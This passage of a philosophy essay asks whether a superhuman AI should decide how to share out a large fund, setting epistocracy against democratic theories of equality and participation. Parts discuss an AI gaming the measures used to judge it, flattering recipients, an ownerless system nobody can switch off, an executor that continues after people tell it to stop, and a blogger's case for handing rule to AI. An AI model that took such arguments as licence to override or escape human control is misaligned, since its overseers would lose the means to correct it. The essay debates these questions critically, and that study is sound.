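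In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right that those who hold political power over them be competent and use it competently. He thinks universal suffrage violates this right, so most countries should restrict the vote to competent citizens. He concedes that this restriction also seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

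*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* explains how an argument of this kind avoids Estlund's question. The paper accepts that a nutritionist may not impose a diet on anyone, however good the diet is. It claims only that ignorance and incompetence are reasons to deny people power over others. But somebody still has to decide, and taking votes from ignorant people gives everyone else more power over them.

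The right to competent government may also give a machine a weaker claim to decide than it first appears to. A good human chess player doesn't become incompetent when a computer beats her. Similarly, if voters can divide a fund acceptably, they don't violate anyone's rights just because a machine would divide it better. But standards of competence rise as better options become available. A surgeon who operated today as a good surgeon did in 1900 would lose her licence, and voters who ignored a much better source of advice might count as incompetent too.

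### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. This answer to Estlund's question doesn't depend on what everyone could accept, or on whether people understand the authority's reasoning. Suppose a trustee has a duty to divide a fund fairly, and picks the fairer of two plans 60 per cent of the time. She would do her duty better by obeying a machine that picks it 95 per cent of the time. If Raz is right, a superhuman system seems to have a stronger claim to authority than any government has ever had.

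In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) accepts much of this but still rejects epistocracy. In his example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the treatment himself directs another passenger to do it. She ought to follow his orders, but his authority depends on her already having a duty to save the patient. Governments claim broader authority, because they tell people what they must do all things considered. A ruler whose authority rested on expertise would therefore need to be an expert in morality as well as medicine.

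Obeying an expert also helps people only if they can identify one. Viehoff argues that they must be better at this than at answering the original question. Suppose several AI systems claim to be superhuman but only one is, and the impostors always recommend the wrong plan. If the genuine system is right 95 per cent of the time and the trustee is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, she benefits from obeying only if she can pick the genuine system more than 63 per cent of the time, because 0.95 × 0.63 is about 0.60.

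Viehoff's condition is too strict if the impostors are merely mediocre. If they are right half the time, for example, the trustee gains as long as she picks the genuine system more than about 22 per cent of the time. But a fund worth trillions of dollars would attract worse impostors, including systems whose owners wanted particular people to get the money.

One way to identify an expert is by results. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but there is no comparable test for moral decisions. People can only judge a moral expert's past decisions by comparing them with their own considered opinions, so a libertarian and a socialist would choose different experts. That is a problem for a political authority, because most people in a country would have to accept the same authority.

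Judging experts by their methods doesn't solve this. People can often agree about who is calm and unbiased, but many people are, so these traits don't single out experts. They are much less likely to agree about who is especially sensitive to injustice.

Viehoff also considers whether people could benefit from an expert without recognising her as one. Small children do this when they obey their parents simply for being their parents. A government could similarly tell everyone to obey any AI system with an official seal. Developers would then have a reason to obtain the seal without building systems that had the judgement it was supposed to indicate. People who didn't know what the seal was for would not notice when it stopped indicating good judgement.

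Someone who repeatedly comes to agree with another person after thinking a question over has some reason to trust that person when time is short. People could have the same reason to trust a machine, as long as they did their thinking without its help, since a persuasive system could otherwise talk them into agreeing.

Viehoff also thinks that if an office already has authority for a reason other than expertise, the people choosing who holds it may take expertise into account, even if the public can't recognise that expertise. A legislature could use this reasoning to give a machine a job within limits set by the legislature. The machine's authority would then come from the legislature rather than from its own superior judgement.

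### Old objections, new ruler

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to be right than any person or group. He then offers an objection that he thinks does apply. His first claim looks strong when the ruler is a machine instead of a class of graduates, but it is stronger for some objections than for others.

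Researchers can test a machine for bias much more thoroughly than they can test a graduate. They can submit the same claim ten thousand times, changing only the claimant's nationality, and if the answers change they can retrain the system and test it again. Bias that nobody can measure in a graduate is therefore much easier to measure in a machine, although such tests are less reliable when answers vary with the wording of a question.

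The worry about an unforeseen flaw becomes more serious with superhuman AI. People have a fair idea of how educated elites go wrong, after centuries of experience with them, but they have never been governed by a superhuman system. If one copy of such a system had a strange blind spot, every copy would share it. Mulligan would want evidence of a flaw. GPT-4o's apparent tendency to value lives differently by nationality, though uncertain, is some evidence that odd flaws exist.

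The objection about self-interest can still apply to a machine, even though it has no children to favour and no use for a dividend. Its developer has interests, including in how much the developer itself must pay into the fund, and the system might have acquired unintended goals during training. Estlund's version of the objection requires only that decisions tend to favour some people's interests, which training could cause even if the system had no motives.

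Giving graduates extra votes is offensive partly because the law then ranks some citizens above others. If the law instead ranked a machine above everyone, it would not rank any citizen above another, provided that no citizen controlled the machine. Estlund's claim that unequal votes place some people permanently under others would then no longer apply in its original form.

But his requirement of general acceptability would still apply. A religious person may believe that nothing without a soul can understand justice. She may be wrong, but she is no more crazy or vicious than the atheist who doubts the pope. Overwhelming evidence might make it unreasonable to deny that a machine forecasts rents better than people do, but it is hard to imagine such evidence that the machine knows how much a novelist deserves compared with a farmer. Donahue's first step therefore works against objections based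 on ranking citizens, but only partly against those based on bias or acceptability.

### What a people achieves by itself

Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. His argument has four steps.

1. It is valuable for a people to have moral achievements of its own.
2. A people achieves something only if the achievement results from its own decisions.
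3. Under AI rule, the machine makes the important decisions.
4. So AI rule deprives a people of something valuable, however good the machine's decisions are.

Swiss history makes the second step plausible. In 1971 Swiss men voted by about two to one to let women vote in national elections. The men of Appenzell Inner Rhodes, a small canton, kept excluding women from cantonal votes until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990. Women gained the vote in both cases, but the male voters could take credit only for the first.

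The example also shows that other people can be left waiting for such achievements. The women of Appenzell would have waited even longer if the court had waited for the men to do the right thing themselves. Suppose a machine would send money to a farmer in Malawi this year, and American voters might do so in ten years. Leaving the decision to the voters gives them a chance to become more generous, but she goes without the money in the meantime and may never get it. Voters who have the chance to do the right thing may also fail to do it, so anyone who makes Donahue's objection has to explain why having the chance is worth the expected failures.

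A defender of AI rule could instead dispute the third step, arguing that deciding to obey a fairer judge might itself be an achievement, much as a drinker does something admirable when he gives a friend his car keys. This is a good reply for the generation that makes the decision. Their grandchildren would inherit the arrangement, and would have made no such decision unless they could reconsider it.

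People could also achieve things together outside government under AI rule, through charities, strikes and protest movements. Swiss women campaigned for decades without a vote, and they probably deserve more credit for winning it in 1971 than the men who finally agreed. Donahue could answer that such efforts matter less if an AI has already decided how to deal with every injustice. That is plausible if the AI runs the whole government, but much less so if it only divides one fund and leaves schools, wars and criminal justice to voters.

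So the objection gives democracy a limited advantage, which is greatest when the decision defines what kind of country people live in and when waiting for them to get it right would harm few others. Sharing out a fortune among neighbours and strangers could well define a country, but waiting would harm people who have no vote. This leaves open whether an equal say matters for other reasons, such as protecting people from domination.

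### Checking a judge nobody can follow

Raz's argument requires that the machine judge better than people do and that people can tell that it does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed the second requirement is met. Rulers and ruled have had roughly similar minds, a condition he calls "cognitive comparability". A superhuman system would not meet this condition, even if it tried to do what people had asked.

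Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a decision. The first is that they cannot see how it was made, either because a company keeps its method secret or because researchers do not yet have the tools to see how a system works. For example, the developer of COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime, withheld its formula as a trade secret. Judges could probably have followed the formula if they had seen it. The second reason is that people could see every step of a machine's reasoning and still be unable to follow it. Rost expects this of a superhuman system, because having to reason in ways that people can follow would take away its advantage.

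That is too pessimistic, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take several minutes with a pencil, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. Mathematicians can verify a proof without knowing how its author thought of it, so a machine whose reasoning people can't follow could still produce a justification they can check.

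A prediction about people is harder to check than a proof, which is valid whatever its author was thinking. A machine may predict that payments in March will keep more families in their homes than payments in June, and its explanation can sound convincing even if the prediction was based on something else. In that case, the explanation gives little reason to trust the prediction.

The alternative is to ignore the reasoning and judge the system by its results. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but he raises two problems. A powerful system changes the world it acts on, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. It may also be able to predict and influence the measures people use to judge it.

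The first problem is less serious for dividing money than for enforcing a treaty, because researchers can compare towns that use the machine with towns that vote. The second problem remains. A system judged by how satisfied recipients say they are might learn to flatter them, which is easier than helping them. Rost thinks this leads to a regress, because overseers would need the machine's own abilities to know whether they were measuring the right things.

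The regress ends in some cases. Parents know whether their children have enough to eat, and overseers can ask them or weigh the children without any superhuman ability. Overseers could also choose some of their measures only after the machine had acted. These checks work for harms visible within a few years, but not for a policy whose main effects take fifty years to appear.

It would also take many decisions to show that a machine's judgement is better. In the earlier example of a machine and a huge electorate, the two disagreed on 14 per cent of questions, and the machine was right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Statisticians would need roughly 60 disagreements to have a good chance of distinguishing this record from luck. That would take more than 400 questions, or more than four centuries for a country that divided one fund a year.

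Researchers could build a track record much faster from smaller forecasts. A system could predict how many recipients in each of 1,000 towns will have a job next year, and researchers could score every prediction. But a long run of successes on ordinary questions is little evidence of how the system would handle a rare one, such as whether to sell the fund's shares in a financial panic. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous error each time it decided, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 decisions without one.

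When one check is weak, people usually rely on another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint somebody else. Rost warns that with a superhuman system these checks would fail together, because all of them depend on overseers who can judge its performance independently. He mentions having several AI systems check one another as a possible remedy, but doesn't analyse it. This would help only if the systems made different mistakes, which is doubtful if they were trained on much the same data.

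Rost also faces the objection that his test is biased, because he takes his standards from democratic theory and then finds that an undemocratic ruler fails them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. This only partly answers the objection, because a test that separates good human institutions from bad ones could still be impossible for any superhuman system to pass. Rost accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change considerably if the machines' reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, so that better tools might make it intelligible.

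Neither kind of check settles how to rank people's claims. Suppose a machine put the farmer first because she is poorer. A voter who thought the novelist had earned the money could understand that reason, accept all the machine's forecasts and still disagree with the ranking.

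## Whether democracy has value apart from its results

Suppose the voter who favoured the novelist loses and the money goes to the farmer. She might mind this less if her fellow citizens outvoted her than if a machine overruled her, even though the payments would be the same. If democracy is valuable only for its results, and nothing else differs, she has no reason to mind one more than the other.

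### Kinds of value

Defenders of democracy rely on different accounts of how something can be good apart from its results. *Democracy's Value* (Ziliotti, 2020) separates intrinsic value, which something has in itself, from the value it has as part of a larger whole. Something has constitutive value when it is a necessary part of a valuable whole. Everyone who joined the March on Washington in 1963 was part of something valuable, but most of them could have stayed at home without changing what the march was. Martin Luther King's presence had constitutive value because the march would not have been the same event without him.

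Philosophers also speak of final value, which something has when people have reason to want it as an end. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that this differs from intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself. For example, a grandmother's ring can be worth keeping for its own sake, even though it would be an ordinary ring if she had never worn it.

Ziliotti reads Thomas Christiano as defending democracy's intrinsic value, because Christiano thinks giving people an equal say is itself a way of treating them as equals. Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson defend its constitutive value as a necessary part of a society of equals, which also has to be free of things like castes. Philip Pettit similarly thinks democratic control is part of being free under a government. On any of these views, people could want an equal say as an end, so it could have final value even without intrinsic value.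 Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, values democracy only for its results.

### Judging a government only by its results

Arneson defines an instrumentalist as someone who thinks a society should have whatever political system would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. An instrumentalist can still support democracy if it produces the best results in most modern countries. The argument against a more basic right to vote has three premises.

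1. A vote is a share of political power, which is power over other people.
2. Nobody has a basic right to power over other people, meaning a right that doesn't depend on the good it does.
3. If nobody has a basic right to political power, it should go wherever the results are best.
4. So people should have an equal vote only where equal votes produce the best results.

Parents' power over their children fits the second premise, because most people think it exists mainly for the children's sake. In earlier work, Arneson compared the claim that everyone is born with a right to an equal vote to the claim that aristocrats are born with a right to rule, and rejected both.

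*An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarizes Arneson's response to the objection that people are equals and should therefore have equal power. He argues that people are unequal in the ways that matter here, because they differ in how willing they are to do political work, how hard they think about justice and how well they can explain their ideas. Equal votes may still be right because they stop corrupt elites from abusing their power, but this justifies them by their results and doesn't make them a basic right.

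Arneson illustrates the argument with five strangers in danger on a steep mountain, who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers, and the two novices ask for an equal vote on the route. He thinks they have no right to one, because their mistakes could kill the others. To test whether they have a weak right that the danger outweighs, he reduces the danger to broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and still finds no right. He also imagines a mountain so tall that the descent lasts for the rest of their lives, to show that his conclusion doesn't depend on the emergency.

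That last version is the least convincing, because people roped together for life would have to decide when to rest, whom to wait for and how to divide the food, as well as which way to go. Knowing about mountains would not qualify the three climbers to decide how much food each person deserved.

Arneson's argument doesn't give experts a right to rule either. Experts might write better laws but leave everyone else less public-spirited and less willing to cooperate, in which case people should keep their equal votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists better laws and good effects on people's characters as the two benefits that instrumentalists usually claim for democracy. Arneson also shares Viehoff's doubt that people could identify the best judges of justice.

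Steven Wall supports instrumentalism indirectly. *Democracy and equality* (2007) argues that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible interpretations, can't justify anything by itself. If so, the main alternative to instrumentalism loses its basis. Li (2022) defends equal votes against Wall's argument for giving some people extra votes, arguing that people have an interest in being equal authors of their political community. A supporter of Wall could still ask why the authorship has to be equal.

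Even if the second premise of the instrumentalist argument is true and nobody has a right to power over others, people may have a complaint when others hold power over them and they hold none in return. An employee with no right to a bonus can still object if everyone else in the office gets one. Most of Arneson's opponents defend a complaint of this sort.

### Four reasons to want an equal say

Christiano argues that democracy has value apart from its results because people need to be able to see that they count equally. *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. If a government divides a fund by need, people who favour equal shares will doubt that it has treated everyone as equals, and if it divides the fund equally, people who favour need will doubt it. No division can convince them all, but everyone can see that each person has one vote,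 whichever plan wins.

Eric Beerbohm objects that people can be more horrified by an atrocity when a majority voted for it. If equal votes always added some value, the vote should make the atrocity slightly less bad. Christiano replies that an assembly that votes to take away a minority's equal standing no longer publicly treats people as equals, so its procedure adds no value. Ziliotti doubts that Christiano can say this. If equality is about the procedure, limits on what the assembly may decide take power away from members who wanted the forbidden option. If equality is also about outcomes, the theory starts to look instrumental. But the same reason can justify both the procedure and limits on a few outcomes, and a rule against abolishing some people's votes hardly denies the equality of those who wanted to abolish them.

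Kolodny thinks democracy has value apart from its results because nobody should have to be another person's inferior. In *Rule Over None II* (2014) he describes three ways one person can stand above another: by having more power, by being able to give orders that the other mostly obeys, and by getting more of the consideration that everyone deserves equally. These relations matter less when people can easily leave them, as an employee can leave a boss. Since people can't easily leave their government, he thinks they need equal influence over it.

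Elected officials also have far more power than ordinary citizens, which seems to count against representative democracy. Ingham answers that unequal power threatens equal status when some people can use it arbitrarily, to suit their personal preferences. A minister who has to carry out a mandate and can lose the next election has less of that kind of power than a king.

Arneson argues that someone who objects to hierarchy as much as Kolodny does might sometimes have to reject democracy. He imagines a version of mid-century Northern Ireland in which Catholics could vote and speak freely, but a permanent Protestant majority passed laws that kept them subordinate. A single egalitarian leader might abolish every such hierarchy except the one between the leader and everyone else. Kolodny can reply that people owe one another equal standing, and that it is not a quantity to maximise. Arneson notes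 that Kolodny would not enslave one person to save two others from slavery, but he thinks his point still holds.

Pettit wants people to be free from domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he says that one person dominates another to the extent that he could interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control this power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A good state protects people from domination by employers, husbands and bullies. Pettit thinks it avoids dominating them itself if citizens share control of it equally and can contest what it does.

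Arneson answers with the example of a troll under a bridge who could stop anyone from crossing but is firmly disposed never to do so, as everybody knows. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the people who cross. But they can still look one another in the eye without fear or deference, which is another of Pettit's tests. Arneson concludes that unused power is much less bad than actual bullying, so a harmless ruler who ended bullying could be worth having. That seems right about the troll, but the example works only because everyone knows for certain that the troll is harmless and will stay that way.

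Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, has a different doubt, which is that democracy doesn't free people from other people's power. No single voter controls the government, so everyone is subject to everyone else. He calls this "symmetrical subjection", meaning that nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. It may be much easier to justify than rule by a king.

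The remaining reason is that people should take part in ruling themselves. Anderson (2009) argues that citizens who set their goals together show respect for one another's authority to choose their own ends. Carol Gould holds that people are free only if they can share in decisions about their shared activities. *Ruling together* (Kapelner 2021) argues that both accounts fall short and offers a related one. In his view, democracy lets citizens serve one another by working together to establish just rules, and this relationship is valuable in itself.

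A citizen who votes against a law and has to obey it is not ruling herself in any obvious sense. Estlund points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will "would also be a right against democracy". Rousseau tried to avoid this problem by arguing that good laws express a "general will" that every citizen shares, so even someone who lost the vote obeys only herself. But Estlund notes that in Rousseau's theory, voting is only a way to discover the general will. A knowing oracle could discover it too, and people who obeyed the oracle would be just as free. Rousseau's argument therefore supports rule by a sufficiently wise machine as much as it supports elections.

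### The same payments without a vote

These theories have different implications when a machine makes the decision. Suppose a machine announces how to divide a $350 billion fund, and its division is exactly the one voters would have chosen in a national vote.

For Arneson, the division is just as good, and the country saves the cost of an election. The only possible loss comes from side effects, such as citizens becoming less interested in public life. That loss is probably small if they still vote on everything else.

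If a machine predicted how people would vote and its prediction replaced the vote, Christiano would find something missing, because people couldn't see for themselves that the prediction was right and would have to trust whoever told them it was. They could check by holding the vote, but that would make the machine unnecessary.

Pettit's answer depends on why the results match. If the machine would have announced a different division had people wanted one, their wishes steer the result much as votes do, at least until something stops the machine from responding to them. Their wishes have no effect on the result if the match is a coincidence. Kolodny's answer depends on who controls the machine.

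On Anderson's view, people lose something when a machine decides for them, even if it tracks their wishes perfectly, because they did not decide together. Parents might feel the same if a hospital's computer named their baby, even if it picked the name they would have chosen. But two parents know each other well, and Kapelner doubts that principles drawn from marriages and friendships carry over to large, anonymous political communities, which most people didn't choose to join. One person among 150 million also has a much smaller part in a decision than a parent does. The loss from a single fund would be real but modest, and it would grow as machines took over more of what people now decide together.

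### A better result

Now suppose the machine's division is slightly better than the voters' choice, and keeps 1 per cent more children out of poverty. Arneson says an undemocratic government is the right choice if it produces even slightly better results than any alternative, so he would use the machine unless its side effects cancelled the gain. Everyone else in this debate can prefer the vote, because they think it has some value that a 1 per cent gain might not outweigh.

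Preferring the vote is much harder if the machine's division is vastly better. Estlund explores this problem by comparing democracy with the right to run one's own life. Other people usually may not interfere with an adult's choices, even to save her from a mistake. They may interfere with a small child's choices because the child falls below some threshold of competence and the adult would prevent sufficiently serious errors. Both conditions must hold, and Estlund calls the combination a "competence gap". Being able to choose better isn't enough, since that would let a good financial adviser take over any client's savings.

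He then asks whether a competence gap could also justify taking votes away from adults. The rule that children can't vote is already a kind of competence test. The right to vote may even be easier to override than the right to run one's own life. Eating badly mainly harms the person who does it, but a voter also makes decisions for other people, and a vote for a bad tax harms everyone who pays it.

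As under Brennan's right to a competent electorate, a machine would not be entitled to replace competent voters merely because it decided better. But the analogy with an adult and her savings is weakest when the machine is vastly better. Suppose the voters' plan would leave ten million children in poverty and the machine's plan would leave one million. That the voters were competent enough would be little comfort to the nine million children whom the machine's plan would have kept out of poverty.

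Estlund finds the same challenge in every theory of political equality he examines. People who object to hierarchy or demand equal power have to explain why avoiding hierarchy or having equal power matters more than having significantly more just laws. He admits that his own requirement, that every reasonable point of view could accept the government's right to rule, faces the same challenge. In *Social equality and the conditional justifiability of political inequality*, Kobayashi (2024) asks social egalitarians such as Kolodny why they should not support an undemocratic regime if it performs better.

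Estlund thinks democracy's defenders still have two possible answers, which they can combine. They can show that equality matters more than better decisions, or that democracy already decides well enough to make the difference small. He doubts that equality will be enough by itself. A superhuman machine would weaken the second answer, so defenders would have to rely more on the first.

### A fair lottery

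A lottery can treat people equally without giving them a say. If officials wrote each of twenty plans on a separate ball and drew one in public, nobody's wishes would affect the result.

Estlund describes one kind of equality as each person having the same probability of deciding the outcome. Suppose five people vote yes or no, with each answer equally likely. A person's vote is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. If one person gets three votes, the equality is lost. Her votes are decisive unless the other four all vote the same way, so she decides 87.5 per cent of the time and each of the others only 12.5 per cent. The lottery preserves the equality because everyone's probability of deciding the outcome is zero.

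Kolodny's ideal permits choosing a plan by lottery. As Arneson notes, it requires only that nobody have more influence than anyone else, so it is met even if nobody has any. Kolodny could still reject the lottery because it would often pick a bad plan. He finds it plausible that social equality rules out some forms of government and that we should choose among the rest by their results. This would favour a vote over a lottery, but only because the vote has better results.

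The lottery is a harder case for Christiano, because anyone can watch the draw and see that it favours nobody. To explain what is wrong with it, he has to say that people have an interest in having their own judgement count, as well as in seeing that they are treated as equals. Pettit would not object to the draw itself, because a random draw can't interfere with anyone, but he would want to know who wrote the list of plans.

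Anderson and others who value taking part have the simplest answer. Christian Rostbøll, quoted by Kapelner, argues that deciding by coin toss makes people's deliberation and judgement meaningless. A person could spend months studying the twenty plans and have no more effect on the outcome than someone who had never heard of them.

Kapelner concludes that theories that base democracy's value on equality are incomplete, because people are equal when they all have the same power and also when none of them has any. Someone might object that it would be perverse to achieve equality by taking away everyone's vote, just as it would be perverse to make a library fair by closing it. He replies that this objection assumes a vote is worth having, which defenders of these theories need to show. To show it, they need to explain why voting is good without appealing to equality, as people can usually do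 for reading.

### A machine with an owner, and one without

Suppose next that the machine belongs to the developer that built it, whose executives can change its instructions. Kolodny and Pettit would both object, even if the executives never changed them, because a few people would stand above everyone else and could alter anyone's payment whenever they liked. Arneson would ask how the executives were likely to behave. He might object too, since people with unchecked power have often abused it.

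Suppose the machine no longer has an owner. Its developer has dissolved, copies run in many countries, and no person can change its instructions. It still divides the fund every year, and people still depend on the payments. Kapelner calls arrangements like this "impersonal rule". His examples include a lottery for choosing policies, a bureaucracy so decentralised that no person or group is in charge, and a "want-collation machine", which he considers a distant but realistic possibility because governments already automate some decisions.

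If undemocratic rule is wrong because it puts one person above another, the ownerless machine seems to avoid that wrong. No citizen has power over the fund, so none has more than another. Kolodny's position could even favour the machine. If social equality permits both the vote and the machine, and results decide between them, the machine is the better choice whenever it divides the money better.

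He could reply that the machine is itself a superior. Whether that makes sense depends on what the machine is like. Drivers obey traffic lights without feeling inferior to them. But people might come to feel inferior to a system that talked to them, judged their claims and gave some of them more than others. If they flattered it in the hope of larger payments, they would be behaving like courtiers, even without a human ruler.

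Pettit's objection is more likely to survive, because he is concerned with uncontrolled power held by any "agent or agency". A fixed formula that pays everyone $1,000 is not an agent, but a system that sets its own plans, predicts how people will react and adjusts their payments to achieve its goals looks much more like one. People who lived on the payments would have to consider what it might do, and they could not stop it. Removing the owner would make this worse in one respect, because a court might then have nobody to give orders to. Kapelner's claim that nobody rules in such a case is convincing for a machine that simply adds up people's wishes, but it may be more accurate to say that a more independent system rules.

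Arneson could compare a machine with excellent goals to the troll under the bridge, whose power harms nobody. But everyone knew the troll's character, and people would find it very hard to be as sure of the character of a superhuman system.

Someone must also have built the ownerless machine and decided how to weigh the farmer's need against the novelist's contribution. The machine would keep dividing the fund according to that decision after its builders had lost control of it. Constitutions also bind people who had no part in writing them, but later generations can usually amend a constitution. If the builders had arranged for their own families to receive more, they would have kept an advantage over everyone else without owning anything.

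It matters even more who could switch the machine off. If a few engineers could do it, they could threaten to stop the payments, which would give them much of an owner's power. If citizens could do it by an equal vote, nobody would be anyone else's superior and the public would have some control. But then voters would have the final say, and the machine would be carrying out a task they had given it. The machine is fully ownerless only if nobody can switch it off, and Kolodny then has no human superior to object to, but Pettit's objection is at its strongest.

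Even then, people might not remain equals. Anyone who worked out how the machine responded to evidence of need could get more money for friends or frighten enemies. Kolodny counts informal as well as formal power, so he would have reason to object to their power too.

Kapelner would still prefer democracy to the ownerless machine, other things being equal. Under the machine, citizens might all receive what justice requires, but they would not secure it for one another. This is close to Donahue's point about a people's moral achievements, but Kapelner is concerned with what citizens do for each other rather than the record they leave.

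### How a real value can be outweighed

Taking part in a decision could matter even when something else matters more, as a promise can. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to take an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but she should still apologise and, if she can, arrange another meeting, because the promise mattered. Similarly, if a machine divided a fund far better than voters could during a famine, a country might be right to use it, but would then have a reason to return the decision to voters when the famine ended. An instrumentalist who expected the same results either way would have no such reason.

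Kapelner accepts that emergencies can outweigh the value he finds in democracy. Beerbohm goes further and thinks that under some conditions democracy has no value at all, because it contributes to a serious injustice. If a majority votes to exclude a religious minority from a fund, Kapelner's position allows someone to say that the vote had some value but the injustice outweighed it. On Beerbohm's view, the excluded people don't have to accept that the vote had any value.

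As a rough illustration, suppose 260 million American adults would each give up $100 a year to keep an equal say over the $350 billion fund, even if it had no effect on how the money was divided. Together they would give up $26 billion, or about 7 per cent of the fund. Losing that say to a machine would then be worthwhile if the machine made the money do 20 per cent more good, but not if it made it do only 5 per cent more.

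The $100 figure is invented, and many people would deny that equal standing has a price. A person who sold her vote for $100 would still have lower standing than her neighbours, even if she was pleased with the money. But anyone who refuses to put a finite value on an equal say has to accept any loss to keep it, including the loss of the nine million children.

The calculation also assumes that the people who benefit from having the vote are the same people who lose by keeping it. Under the earlier logarithmic assumption about income and wellbeing, taking $100 from each of 260 million people with incomes of $50,000 would reduce their total wellbeing by about as much as giving $1,000 each to 473,000 people living on $500 a year would increase theirs. Those payments would total only $473 million, or 0.14 per cent of the fund. If the machine would send that much abroad and the voters would not,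 the gain to foreigners could cancel the whole value of the vote to Americans. But voters or a developer could send the same money without a machine, so this is a better argument for helping foreigners than for giving up elections. Any fixed value of participation also matters less as the stakes grow, and they could extend to the fate of everyone who will ever live.

How much an equal say matters also depends on whether the decision gives people power over one another. Estlund contrasts a vote on street names with a vote on speed limits. Someone with extra votes on street names has more influence over the outcome but doesn't clearly have power over anybody, whereas extra votes on speed limits help that person make rules that the police will enforce on everyone else. The objection to being under someone else's power therefore applies more strongly to a machine that taxes AI profits than to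 one that only shares out a gift nobody depends on.

A national vote in the United States doesn't give the farmer in Malawi equal standing. Estlund describes officials from a colonising country who have extra power over the colony's laws, and he points out that people can have one vote each and still hold power over others who have no such power over them. The farmer isn't subject to American tax law, so her position is less bad than a colonial subject's. But American voters can decide whether she gets anything, and she has no say in what they get.

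## Whether and how to hand the decision to a superhuman system

Even if a country were convinced that a superhuman system would divide the benefits of AI better than its voters, it would still have to choose how much of the decision to hand over. The system could advise voters, vote on their behalf, carry out what they would want if they had thought harder, or rule.

### Four jobs for one machine

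Suppose the system concludes that a $350 billion fund would do the most good if a fifth of it went abroad, but most American voters want to keep all of it in the United States.

| Role | What happens to the fund | What is left of deference to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The system argues for sending money abroad, but the money stays at home unless voters change their minds | All of it |
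| Proxy | A copy votes for each citizen as it expects she would, and the money stays at home | Much, if people check and correct their proxies |
| Executor | The system pays out whatever people would choose if they were wiser and better informed | None to any decision people have made, some to their values |
| Ruler | A fifth goes abroad | None, unless people can take the power back |

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants to develop the first two roles. His essay *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press, which gave people the knowledge to demand better government. He cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that more newspaper coverage left American voters better informed and less partisan, and made their legislators work harder. An AI adviser could do more, but its advice depends on its sources. Hall's group found that AI models recommended the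 Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan, apparently because the models had access to the party's website but to very little from established newspapers.

Hall would also give each citizen an AI delegate that follows council meetings, claims benefits she has overlooked and suggests how to vote. He describes three defects besides the prediction errors that researchers found in digital twins. AI agents were more likely to voice Marxist grievances after he gave them dull, repetitive work, so a delegate's politics may drift away from its user's. Small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed an AI's voting recommendations. And the company that built the model can alter the delegate at any time, which is especially serious because the delegates would be voting on how much their makers had to pay. Hall, who discloses that he does paid consulting for Meta, wants delegates to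 owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical checks that would expose a breach.

The executor's role comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this will give him box B. Yudkowsky's system would do the same for humanity by predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

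Some voters, like Fred, are mistaken about a fact. A person who votes to keep the fund at home because she thinks foreign aid already takes a quarter of the federal budget might choose differently if she knew the true figure. But a voter who knows all the figures and still puts her compatriots first has made no factual mistake. The system could predict that a wiser version of her would be more generous only by relying on a view of wisdom that she may not share.

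The executor's clear advantage over a national vote is that it would consult the wishes of all humanity, including the farmer in Malawi. It is also less rigid than it sounds. In a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to change the process, or even to replace the AI with something else. But if living people told the executor to stop, and it calculated that wiser versions of them would want it to continue, it would continue. A developer that followed it would therefore be deferring to a prediction of what wiser people would want, rather than to a democratic decision.

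### The case for letting it rule

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a detailed case for giving AI the ruler's role. He argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, which would presumably include who gets the benefits of AI. These systems would reason about ethics and change their values when they found good arguments for doing so.

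His three main reasons are virtue, competence and speed. On virtue, he argues that evolution made people only moderately kind and honest, whereas developers can aim for those qualities directly. He thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and that he would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to most presidents' if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Competence matters because a world with superintelligence will face problems nobody has solved before, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. Speed matters because some of those problems may need an answer sooner than people can give one.

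Speed matters much less for sharing out a fund, which pays people perhaps once a year, than for stopping an attack. The argument from virtue depends on developers aiming for virtue and succeeding, and a system's pleasant conversation is weak evidence that they have. Competence is the best of the three reasons, and it leads to his most effective argument against keeping the machine as an adviser, which is that advice helps only if people take it. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and American voters could accept that a payment does 55 times as much good abroad and still keep the money.

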